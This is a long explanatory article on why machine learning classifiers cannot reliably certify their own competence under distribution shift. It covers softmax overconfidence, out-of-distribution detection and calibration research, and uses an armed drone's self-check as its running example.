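# Why Machine Learning Systems Cannot Reliably Certify Their Own Competence Under Distribution Shift

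## What would it take for a machine learning system to certify its own competence?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of categories. Engineers collect examples that people have already labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of those labels. The engineers then run the finished classifier on test data, which are labelled examples they kept out of the training. Its accuracy is the share of these it classifies correctly. Most classifiers also output a confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Confidence appeals to anyone who must act on the answers, because it seems to offer a way to use a system only where it is competent.

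Statisticians describe the source of a set of examples as a distribution, which covers which inputs occur, how often, and with which labels. Testing predicts a system's performance in use if the training data, the test data and the data it receives in use share one distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption" and observes that developers often make it for machines that will work in an open world. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use.

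Suppose an armed uncrewed aircraft carries a classifier that labels each vehicle below it military or civilian. The aircraft may fire only at vehicles labeled "military", and only if a self-check passes. A self-check is any test a system runs on its own inputs or outputs to decide whether it may act. The simplest one compares the classifier's confidence with a threshold. Even if the classifier is very good on average, the self-check may not be reliable after conditions change, which is when the designers most need it.

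An American general described a failure of this sort in 2021, reported in the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target recogniser had worked well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. These figures come from the general's remarks and are not backed by published test data. If the recogniser's confidence stayed near 90% throughout, a self-check that accepted answers above 80% confidence would have let nearly all the wrong ones through.

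### How scores become confidence

The last stage of a typical neural network produces one raw score for each class. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into numbers that look like probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the scores are 2 for "military" and 0 for "civilian", the confidence in "military" is e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88.

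Only the gap between the scores affects the result. Scores of −8 and −10 also give 0.88, even if such low values would make an engineer suspect that the object is neither. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) give the example of a program that reads handwritten zip codes and receives a picture of a squashed bug. The probabilities must sum to one over the ten digits, so the program has to pick a digit. They argue that adding an eleventh option for "none of the above" does not solve the problem, because developers have no data that represent everything the option would have to cover.

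The formula does not guarantee that answers given with 0.88 confidence are right 88% of the time. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Rudner and Toner give the example of a program that looks for disease in images of the retina. If it is calibrated, eight in ten of the images to which it gives an 80% chance of disease show a diseased eye. Researchers condense the disagreement across all confidence levels into one number, the calibration error. Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. On a road where 70% of the traffic is civilian, a program that answers "civilian, 70%" for every vehicle is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish civilian vehicles from others.

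A useful confidence score must also separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are not, so that a designer can add abstention. A system abstains when it declines to answer or act, for example by withholding fire, because a score fails a threshold.

### What can change between the test and the field

The distribution p(x, y) of images x and their true labels y can be written as two different products. One is p(x)·p(y | x), the frequency of each image times the chance of each label given the image. The other is p(y)·p(x | y), the frequency of each label times the chance of each image given the label. Most of the standard kinds of shift change one factor and keep the other factor in the same product fixed.

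Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x), so the mix of images changes while the correct label for any given image stays the same. Weather is an obvious example in aerial imagery. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect using aerial images of a simulated city. An object detector was trained on 1,000 images without weather effects to find four classes of object, including vehicles. It was scored by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector scored 0.68 on new clear-weather images, but 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on three test sets that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and maple leaves. Detectors trained on images with one dominant kind of weather scored 0.55 to 0.57 on the first mixed set, but only about 0.32 on the hardest.

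Accuracy losses on real photographs can be milder. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks to classify scenes in aerial images, then tested them on the same kinds of scene from two other collections. The accuracy of their smallest network fell from 97.5% to 88.2% on one collection and from 98.2% to 84.4% on the other. As they acknowledge, changing the collection alters several things at once, so these drops cannot be attributed to a single cause. In the field, the causes are often mundane. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, mountings that loosen and vibrate, more fog than planned for, and users who take a machine somewhere its designers never intended.

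Label shift changes how frequent each class is, p(y), but not what its members look like, p(x | y). Suppose the vehicle classifier correctly labels 95% of military vehicles and 95% of civilian ones, and that half the vehicles in its test data were military. Then 95% of its "military" labels were correct. If it is then used over a road where one vehicle in twenty is military, 2,000 vehicles will include 100 military ones. It labels 95 of those correctly, but it also labels 95 of the 1,900 civilian vehicles "military". Half of its "military" labels are now wrong, even though its overall accuracy is still 95% and no individual vehicle looks unusual.

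An aircraft whose classifier was trained on images from a region without combine harvesters may fly over one, and the classifier will still label it "military" or "civilian" with some confidence. Such an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a source other than the training distribution, often from a class absent from the training data. Hodge and colleagues depict "label shift" as the arrival of a new class, whereas the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning reserves the term for a change in the frequency of existing classes. The narrower usage is worth keeping because statisticians can often correct for a change in frequencies but usually not for an unknown class.

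The meaning of an appearance can also change, which textbooks call concept shift. Suppose pickup trucks in the training region belonged to farmers, but an armed group in the next valley drives the same model in the same colour. The images are the same, so p(x) is unchanged, but p(y | x) is different. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), this can happen where classes "are defined relative to some frame of reference". "Military" is such a class, since it depends on who is using the vehicle and for what. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that coping with concept shift inevitably requires a further phase of learning, possibly with new labelled examples.

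Concept shift also gives the shortest proof that no self-check can work against every possible change. Dive into Deep Learning describes a pathological case in which all cats become dogs and all dogs become cats while the pictures stay the same. A self-check that uses only the picture and whatever the network computes from it receives the same inputs as before, so it passes just as often, even though a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time. Any guarantee therefore needs some assumption about how conditions in the field may differ from those in the test. The same chapter adds that, under suitable restrictions, algorithms can detect a shift and sometimes adapt to it without new labels.

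### Three claims, and the evidence for each

*A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) separates a system's prediction from its self-assessment, a second output about how reliable the prediction is. A self-assessment can amount to several different claims, though people speak loosely of a system that "knows when it is wrong".

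Reporting 95% confidence in an answer amounts to claiming that the answer is probably right. A single answer is either right or wrong, so testing the claim requires collecting many answers with confidence near 95%, obtaining their true labels, and counting how many are right. The count supports the claim for later answers only if they come from conditions like those of the sample. After the harmless-looking change of traffic described above, the share of "military" labels that are right falls from 95% to 50%, while the confidence, which was accurate on the test data, does not change.

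**"My error rate here is below x."** This claim covers a whole stretch of operation, and the evidence for it is a random sample of labelled cases from the place where the system is operating. If 300 randomly drawn vehicles produce no errors, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, because a classifier with an error rate of 1% or more would classify all 300 correctly less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049).

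A machine learning system can already certify itself without a separate test set, but only for unseen examples from the same distribution as its training data. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) describes self-certified learning, which uses the same data to train a network and to compute an upper bound on its error. The method applies to networks whose weights are partly random. The bound combines the error on the data with a penalty that grows as training moves the weights away from a starting point, and it holds with high probability. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) compares such bounds with those from ordinary test sets. To extend the claim to different inputs, such as the terrain in the next valley, the system needs field labels, which are true answers for inputs it encounters in use. These must come from a source other than the system, and an aircraft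 in flight seldom has one.

Certifying the claim "This input is of a kind I was tested on" requires no true labels from the field, which is a large part of its appeal. It does require a record of the tested conditions, a way to measure how far a new input lies from them, and some idea of what unfamiliar inputs will be like. Canal and colleagues warn that an out-of-distribution score is "generally ill-defined" without assumptions about the shift. The measurement can also be weak. Almansour and Tonguz tried six scores that judge one image at a time. Given one image from the home collection and one from elsewhere, the scores ranked the pair correctly between 71% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

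Even a perfect measure of how familiar an input is would not show whether the system's answer is correct. Safety engineers define the conditions for which they have assured a system, called its operational design domain, and their safety claims hold only inside it. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system can fail well inside that domain. If a traffic-sign reader built for European roads encounters a Chinese sign, a monitor should flag it. But the reader may also fail on a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images, or on an ordinary one that it happened not to learn in training.

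### Certificates and estimates

Each of the three claims can be made in a strong form, as a certificate, or in a weak form, as an estimate. A certificate is a statement about error that is guaranteed to hold under stated assumptions, such as the 1% ceiling after 300 faultless tests. An estimate is a figure that is often right but comes without that guarantee. Softmax confidence is an estimate, and so is a familiarity score that has done well on past examples.

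Estimates can be very good, and a sensible engineer uses them, but they don't include any statement of when they will fail. A certificate does, in its assumptions, though these help only if somebody can check them. For instance, conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, provided the new case is exchangeable with the old ones (roughly, that it could trade places with them without altering the odds). Rudner and Toner conclude that mathematical guarantees about a model's uncertainty are not currently available "without using unrealistic assumptions", and that the best available alternative is good behaviour in carefully designed tests.

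To certify its own competence after a distribution shift, a system needs a guarantee that holds under some assumption about the shift, and grounds for believing that assumption at the time. Mathematics can supply the guarantee, but the grounds have to come from unlabelled inputs, if those are informative enough, or from someone outside the system. Whether an assumption is realistic depends on the job. A camera fixed above a factory line may satisfy an assumption that an aircraft over a battlefield will not.

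### What the firing rule asks of the self-check

Canal and colleagues work through the closest published example to the armed aircraft, a hypothetical surveillance drone that follows vehicles but does not fire on them. It classifies each vehicle as friendly military, adversary military or civilian. An algorithm weighs the classifier's probabilities against penalties of 50 for following a friendly vehicle, 75 for following a civilian one and 100 for ignoring an adversary. If the only alternatives are "adversary" and "civilian", following has the lower expected penalty once the probability of "adversary" passes 75/175, or about 43%.

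The threshold for acting rises with the harm a wrong action would do. If a commander judges that firing on a civilian vehicle is 99 times as bad as letting a military one go, the same arithmetic forbids firing unless the vehicle is at least 99% likely to be military. The rule then depends on the system's confidence being accurate in a narrow band near the top of the scale. At 99% confidence, the designers expect one error in a hundred. If the actual error rate in that band is one in four, the rule permits strikes that the commander's own weighting of the harms prohibits.

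A good average does not protect against this. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are second-hand, from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, and they measure the accuracy of the system's answers, not the reliability of its confidence. A useful self-check would have to reject answers far more often in fog than in sunshine, which it cannot do if fog makes its confidence unreliable too. In the same article, the director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian maker of semi-autonomous drones, says that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged, and that a human operator always gives the final command to strike. In the armed aircraft,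 that decision depends on the self-check instead.

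## Why are neural networks confident about inputs unlike their training data?

Classifiers in a large family of neural networks become more confident as their inputs move further from the training data, at least once the inputs are far enough away. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses little more than the geometry of straight lines to prove that the network's confidence eventually approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

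### From straight lines to near certainty

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and passes the results through a simple function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, this function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on, passing its result forward unchanged, or off, outputting zero. As long as no unit switches, each class score is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant, and it changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. The points where units switch divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights and constants.

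Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a growing factor α moves it outward along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't return to one it has left, and since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. There, each class score equals a slope times α plus a constant, and the gap between any two scores has the same form. Unless the two scores have equal slopes, the gap grows without limit.

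With two classes, the softmax formula gives the leading class a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the score gap. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. A hypothetical classifier labels vehicles by engine heat alone, and every engine in its training data read between 0 and 10. Near the top of that range and beyond it, the gap in favour of "military" is half the reading minus 2. The hottest engine in training therefore gets a gap of 3 and a confidence of 95%, while a reading of 24, far outside the training range, gets a gap of 10 and a confidence of 99.995%.

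The theorem states this for any number of classes. In each region, the scores are Vx + a, where x is the input, V is a table of slopes with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. Suppose that no region's table has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 such that the network gives some class at least 1 − ε confidence on the input αx, and the confidence tends to 1 as α grows. The exceptions are inputs for which two classes tie for the steepest slope, and together they have zero volume. The result covers convolutional and residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling, because they all keep the scores in the form Vx + a within each region. A network with identical rows in all its outer regions would avoid this high confidence, but Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine that ordinary training would produce one, and they knew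 of no way to enforce it.

Adjusting the softmax after training does not help. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment, divides all the scores by a constant, but the gap between them still grows without limit. A confidence threshold does not help either, because the most distant inputs pass it most easily. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the problem to other measures of uncertainty, which also settle at fixed values far from the data. These include several measures computed by comparing the answers of a group of ReLU networks.

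Some classifiers do become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network scores each class by adding up functions that each peak at a training example and shrink toward zero with distance from it. Far from every example, all the classes score about zero and the confidence falls to an even split, or 10% for ten classes. Hein and colleagues also proved this and gave a formula for how far away an input must be.

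### What the theorem leaves open about images

Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so a ray soon leaves the set of valid images. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. Experiments are needed to determine how confident a network is about the unusual images a camera can produce.

They trained networks on four collections of small images, which were handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), and two sets of everyday objects with 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They then multiplied images of random noise by growing factors until each network was 99.9% confident, which always happened eventually. Over 10,000 trials per network, the median factor ranged from 1.5 for the digit network to 28.1 for the house-number network. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values,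 between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still received confidence above 95%. Many valid images therefore receive unjustifiably high confidence, but these were found by searching for high confidence, so they don't show how often a camera would produce such an image.

A fairer test used blurred noise without any search. Average confidence was 46% for the digit network, 61% for CIFAR-100, 72% for house numbers and 83% for CIFAR-10. Real photographs of unfamiliar things also received high confidence. With a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of its own test images, the CIFAR-10 network also accepted 78% of the house numbers and 72% of the CIFAR-100 images. Its confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but not by enough to separate them. The theorem alone does not explain these figures, because it describes the limit along an infinite ray and all of these images are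 at finite distances.

### Repairs for inputs far from the data

One remedy is to train the network to give low confidence on noise. Hein and colleagues made half of every training batch out of noise images and penalised any confidence on them above an even split across the classes. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image, within limits, to make the network as confident as possible, then penalised that confidence. Neither version reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. The network's average confidence changed as follows.

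| Images given to the CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary training | Noise training | Worst-case noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Blurred noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Objects from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Worst-case training works completely on noise and fairly well on house numbers, but it does nothing for photographs of classrooms or other objects. The theorem also still applies to networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10, the training raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, while on CIFAR-100 the median was 9.9 after training.

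In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) changed the architecture instead. They added a "none of these" class. An ordinary class score is a weighted sum of the features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The extra class's score is a weighted sum of the squared features, with positive weights. Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow in proportion to α, so the ordinary scores grow like α and the extra score grows like α². Rashid and colleagues proved that, under a condition like the one in the original theorem, the extra class eventually has the highest score for almost any starting input.

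The test inputs were noise multiplied by 10,000, and the thresholds accepted 95% of familiar images. Ordinary networks accepted at least 99.4% of the scaled noise on all five image collections, while networks with the squared score accepted none. Networks with an extra class that used an ordinary score, trained on the same examples of unfamiliar images, were inconsistent, accepting none of the scaled noise on one collection and an average of 80% on another.

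### Why these repairs do not reach nearby inputs

A combine harvester seen from the air has ordinary pixel values and, like many military vehicles, has wheels, metal edges and a shadow. Its features are therefore of ordinary size, so a guarantee about very large features does not apply to it. Suppose a network has a single positive feature g, and scores "military" as 2g, "civilian" as 0 and "none of these" as 0.1g². "None of these" outscores "military" only when g exceeds 20. If military vehicles in the training data produce values around 3 and the harvester produces 4, the scores are 8, 0 and 1.6, and the network labels the harvester "military" with 99.8% confidence. Training could have raised the "none of these" score at g = 4, but only with examples of unfamiliar objects that look like the harvester.

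Rashid and colleagues also compared methods on six more realistic test sets (two of them still noise). The ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted an average of 51% of unfamiliar images. Adding the squared "none" class reduced this to 6.0%, but the unsquared one, which has no guarantee far from the training data, did just as well at 5.7%. A rival method, which measures how close an image's features are to those of the training data, rejected every far-away input but accepted 38% of the realistic ones. The squared score protects against distant inputs, while the improvement on realistic images most likely came from the 300,000 varied pictures used as examples of "none of these". Rudner and Toner's objection to such a class still holds, since no collection of examples can represent every unfamiliar object.

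Training on better-chosen examples can reduce overconfidence on a wider range of unfamiliar inputs. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) retested noise training on a newer network and again found that it reduced confidence much more on noise than on photographs similar to the training images. Worst-case noise training reduced average confidence from 87% to 10% on uniform noise, but only from 86% to 82% on CIFAR-100 images. Their own method generates images that blend features of different training examples and trains the network to be unsure about them. It reduced confidence on CIFAR-100 images to 65%, still far above the 10% of an even split between classes, and raised the error on familiar images from 5.8% to 7.5%.

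However, high confidence is sometimes appropriate for an unfamiliar class. When Hein and colleagues tested their digit-recognition network on handwritten letters, its average confidence was 82%, or 75% after training with worst-case noise. Some of that confidence is justified because a handwritten "o" can be identical to a zero.

"Near" and "far" have a second meaning in this research. The theorem concerns distance in pixel values, whereas tests of detectors usually grade valid photographs by how similar their content is to the training classes. For example, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) applies "near" to a test set of 49,000 photographs whose 980 classes come from the same parent collection as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard set of training photographs. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400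 images from this test set and found that about 42% of those they could judge contained an object from ImageNet's classes, so a network that was confident about one of those images may have been right.

### Do large pretrained models still show the effect?

Transformers, the architecture behind most large vision and language models, differ from the networks in the theorem. They use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard spread for each input, so multiplying the input by 1,000 has little effect on the layers that follow. Rashid and colleagues point out that the class scores of such a network stay within bounds, so its confidence cannot approach 100% along a ray as the theorem describes. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result for infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead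 of a class. In its experiments with small networks, the outputs levelled off outside the training range. Confidence can still be very high when scores are bounded, because a gap between two class scores that levels off at 10 gives 99.995% confidence.

Replacing ReLU with a smoother function does not reliably solve the problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a network built with GELU, a common substitute, and found that its output diverged in both directions, even though GELU itself flattens out on one side.

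The clearest evidence on large vision models comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who tested a vision transformer trained first on a larger, similar image collection and then on ImageNet. They set its confidence threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The model rejected every plain black, white and grey image, and accepted at most 0.5% of the images in the noise tests they highlight. It showed almost none of the overconfidence that older networks had on such crude inputs.

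Detection was less reliable for classes that resemble a training class. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 5,879 photographs by hand to make sure they contained no ImageNet object. The best detector they tried used the same transformer but measured distances between features instead of confidence. It still accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of those of donuts, which it confused with bagels. A transformer trained on the larger collection, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the seals correctly, so they could be recognised. The first network did not separate them from sea lions because nothing in the 1,000-class task required it to.

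Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can produce confident answers without an image. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that such models describe images that nobody supplied, and that these descriptions are not noticeably different from descriptions of real images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that training causes this, because training images are never missing or mismatched and a model that ignores the image can do almost as well as one that uses it. On 46% of the questions in that paper's tests, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image.

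Replacing the picture with a detailed written description also makes confidence less reliable. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that this raised a vision-language model's calibration error from 0.088 to 0.254, because accuracy fell while confidence stayed high. Calibration partly recovered when the model was given a new picture generated from the description, even though that picture could contain no more information about the original scene than the description did. Lost detail therefore explains only part of the overconfidence, and the rest seems to come from using a kind of input the model rarely saw in training.

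## Does calibration survive a change of conditions?

A classifier can also be overconfident about the classes it was trained on. Fog, a new camera or a different landscape may make it misclassify ordinary trucks more often, and it stays calibrated only if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy. Researchers test this by training a classifier, changing the test data in a known way, and comparing confidence with accuracy on the changed data. In most of these experiments confidence falls too little, though some methods make the calibration error much smaller.

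### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort labelled test answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of that bin's answers that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose one bin holds 600 of 1,000 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 570 of them (95%) are right. The other bin holds 400 answers with an average confidence of 75%, and 240 of them (60%) are right. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are 0 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

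A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful, like the program that answered "civilian, 70%" for every vehicle. Calibration errors within a bin can also cancel out. If half the answers in a bin have 91% confidence and are right 99% of the time, and the other half have 99% confidence and are right 91% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, even though the more confident answers are less reliable.

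ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) puts equal numbers of answers in each of 15 bins, because accurate networks give mostly high confidence and would leave some equal-width bins nearly empty. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 bins of equal width. Small differences between ECE figures from different papers therefore mean little. Many researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. It needs no bins, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving honest probabilities, but it combines calibration and accuracy in one number.

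### One number to divide by

Temperature scaling is the most common way to fix a badly calibrated network. Engineers divide every class score by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. They choose the T that makes the true labels most probable on labelled examples held out of training. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

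Suppose a two-class network gives every answer 95% confidence. Under the original conditions, 95% of its answers are right, so the ECE is zero and the best temperature is 1. Under the new conditions, only 70% are right, and the ECE is 0.25. A confidence of 95% corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and a confidence of 70% to a gap of ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The temperature that corrects the error is the ratio of the larger gap to the smaller, about 3.5.

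To choose 3.5, the engineers had to know that field accuracy was 70%. If they guess 3.5 in advance and the aircraft flies in clear weather, the model's confidence is 70% while its accuracy is 95%, and the ECE is 0.25 again. Temperature scaling also cannot change how a two-class model ranks its answers by confidence. It can only move all the confidences up or down relative to a fixed threshold. At a temperature of 3.5, a 99% confidence threshold requires a score gap of 16 instead of 4.6.

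Other calibration methods share temperature scaling's dependence on field accuracy. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proved that, for two classes, a method for perfect calibration can be turned into a method for perfect accuracy prediction, and vice versa. If a procedure could return perfectly calibrated probabilities for any batch of unlabelled field inputs, an engineer could apply it separately to the vehicles the classifier labels "military" and those it labels "civilian", add up the probabilities that the labels are right, and divide by the number of vehicles to get the exact accuracy. Conversely, an engineer who could predict accuracy perfectly on any batch could group inputs by raw score, and the accuracy within each group would be the calibrated confidence for that score. Whether a system can estimate its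 accuracy without field labels depends on assumptions about the shift.

### The 2019 benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), set the pattern for this research. They trained residual networks, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. They then tested the networks on 80 altered copies of each test set, made by applying 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The correct labels stayed the same.

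The study compared plain softmax confidence and temperature scaling with several methods that average many predictions. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. Dropout repeats a prediction many times with one network, switching off random units each time, and averages the results. Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for each weight, then samples networks from them and averages their predictions.

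All the methods had similarly low calibration errors when the corruption was weak. As it grew stronger, temperature scaling's error rose sharply, and ensembles had the lowest error. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across all the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
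| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, and on CIFAR-10 its lower quartile, 0.022, was better than the ensemble's 0.031. But an engineer who had compared the methods only under mild conditions would have had little reason to train ten networks. Most of the ensemble's gain came from the first five networks, with smaller improvements up to 50. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, so the gain did not come simply from having more weights.

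The ranking of methods was less consistent on other data. Ovadia and colleagues also trained a network on 37 million records of online advertisements to predict clicks, then replaced some of the entries with random ones. Temperature scaling made calibration worse than leaving the network unadjusted, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097. The ensemble scored 0.100, and dropout did best at 0.085. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on the original images but had the best Brier score when they were strongly rotated or shifted. The researchers found it hard to make variational inference work on ImageNet at all.

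### Rehearsing the shift

If a temperature fitted on clean data is too low for the field, engineers can fit it on deliberately damaged data instead. Salvador and colleagues made five increasingly pixelated copies of their labelled calibration images and fitted a separate temperature to each copy and to the originals. In the field, their method computes the network's average confidence on unlabelled images and uses the temperature from the calibration set with the closest average confidence. A simpler version fits one temperature to all six sets together.

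The matching method worked well for several shifts that did not involve pixelation. On black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes, the ECE was 22.3% with plain softmax, 16.1% with ordinary temperature scaling and 10.7% with matching. But matching did not help a network adapted from artistic images to clip art of household and office objects, where the ECE was 27.9% with plain softmax and 28.1% with matching. Average confidence is a good guide to the right temperature only if it falls as accuracy falls. If a network stays confident while making more mistakes, the method gives it a temperature meant for mildly damaged images.

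### Realistic shifts

Artificial blur and noise may be a poor guide to what happens when a hospital buys a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more natural changes. In one task, the models learned to grade eye disease from American images and were then tested on images from France and India. In other tasks, the change was in the mammography scanner, the stain on tissue samples or the places where cameras photographed wildlife. The team combined each of five training methods with each of ten methods for adjusting confidence afterwards.

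For a single network, the best adjustment was one of the simplest. The researchers added photographs of textures to the labelled calibration images, about one for every ten, and gave each texture a target of equal probability for every class. Then they fitted a temperature as usual. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, although the textures were unrelated to them. More elaborate methods designed for shifted data did no better once every method could use the textures.

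In temperature scaling, including the textures favors low confidence, so the fit produces a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. This helps under shifted conditions if the network is overconfident there, but it can leave the network underconfident under the original conditions. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration under the original conditions often got worse. The textures moved the temperature in the direction that is usually needed, but they provided no information about how much a particular shift would reduce accuracy.

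Changing the training can also help. Label smoothing replaces the 100% target for the correct class with a slightly lower number, and entropy regularisation penalises confident predictions. Together they gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks when nobody adjusted the confidence afterwards. On two tasks that tested known categories with new subgroups, such as different breeds of animal, they halved ECE compared with ordinary training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a later method had a lower ECE than most of its rivals at every strength of artificial corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

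The largest improvement came from starting with a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large and varied dataset. Networks fine-tuned from such models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, with every adjustment tested. A comparison between networks of the same size suggested that the earlier training caused this, since larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. Adding textures to the calibration data still helped the fine-tuned networks.

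Ensembles of only three networks improved calibration further. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging worked better than adjusting the average. With ensembles, adding textures often made calibration worse, probably because averaging had already lowered the confidence. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, each with its own ordinary temperature.

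### Aerial images under cloud

The evidence most relevant to the armed aircraft is less encouraging. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on its features for four tasks, such as recognising types of land use. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images.

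On clean images, the aerial and everyday encoders were both about 84% accurate, with ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. Under medium cloud, average accuracy fell to 34%, and all but one encoder had an ECE above 0.2. Under complete cloud, accuracy fell to 15% and ECEs ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Low accuracy is expected when cloud hides the scene, but a calibrated classifier would have reported very low confidence. Motion blur did less damage, and at medium strength 13 of the 16 encoders had ECEs below 0.2.

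Specialised training did not help, and the encoders that had it were more overconfident under shift. On the two tasks where every encoder received the same colour images, the average ECE under medium cloud was 0.44 for encoders trained on aerial images and 0.25 for those trained on everyday images. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that aerial training teaches an encoder to produce nearly the same features when an image is degraded. The small classifier would then receive nearly the same input and remain confident, even though the features had lost the information it needs. They measured such a pattern but treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

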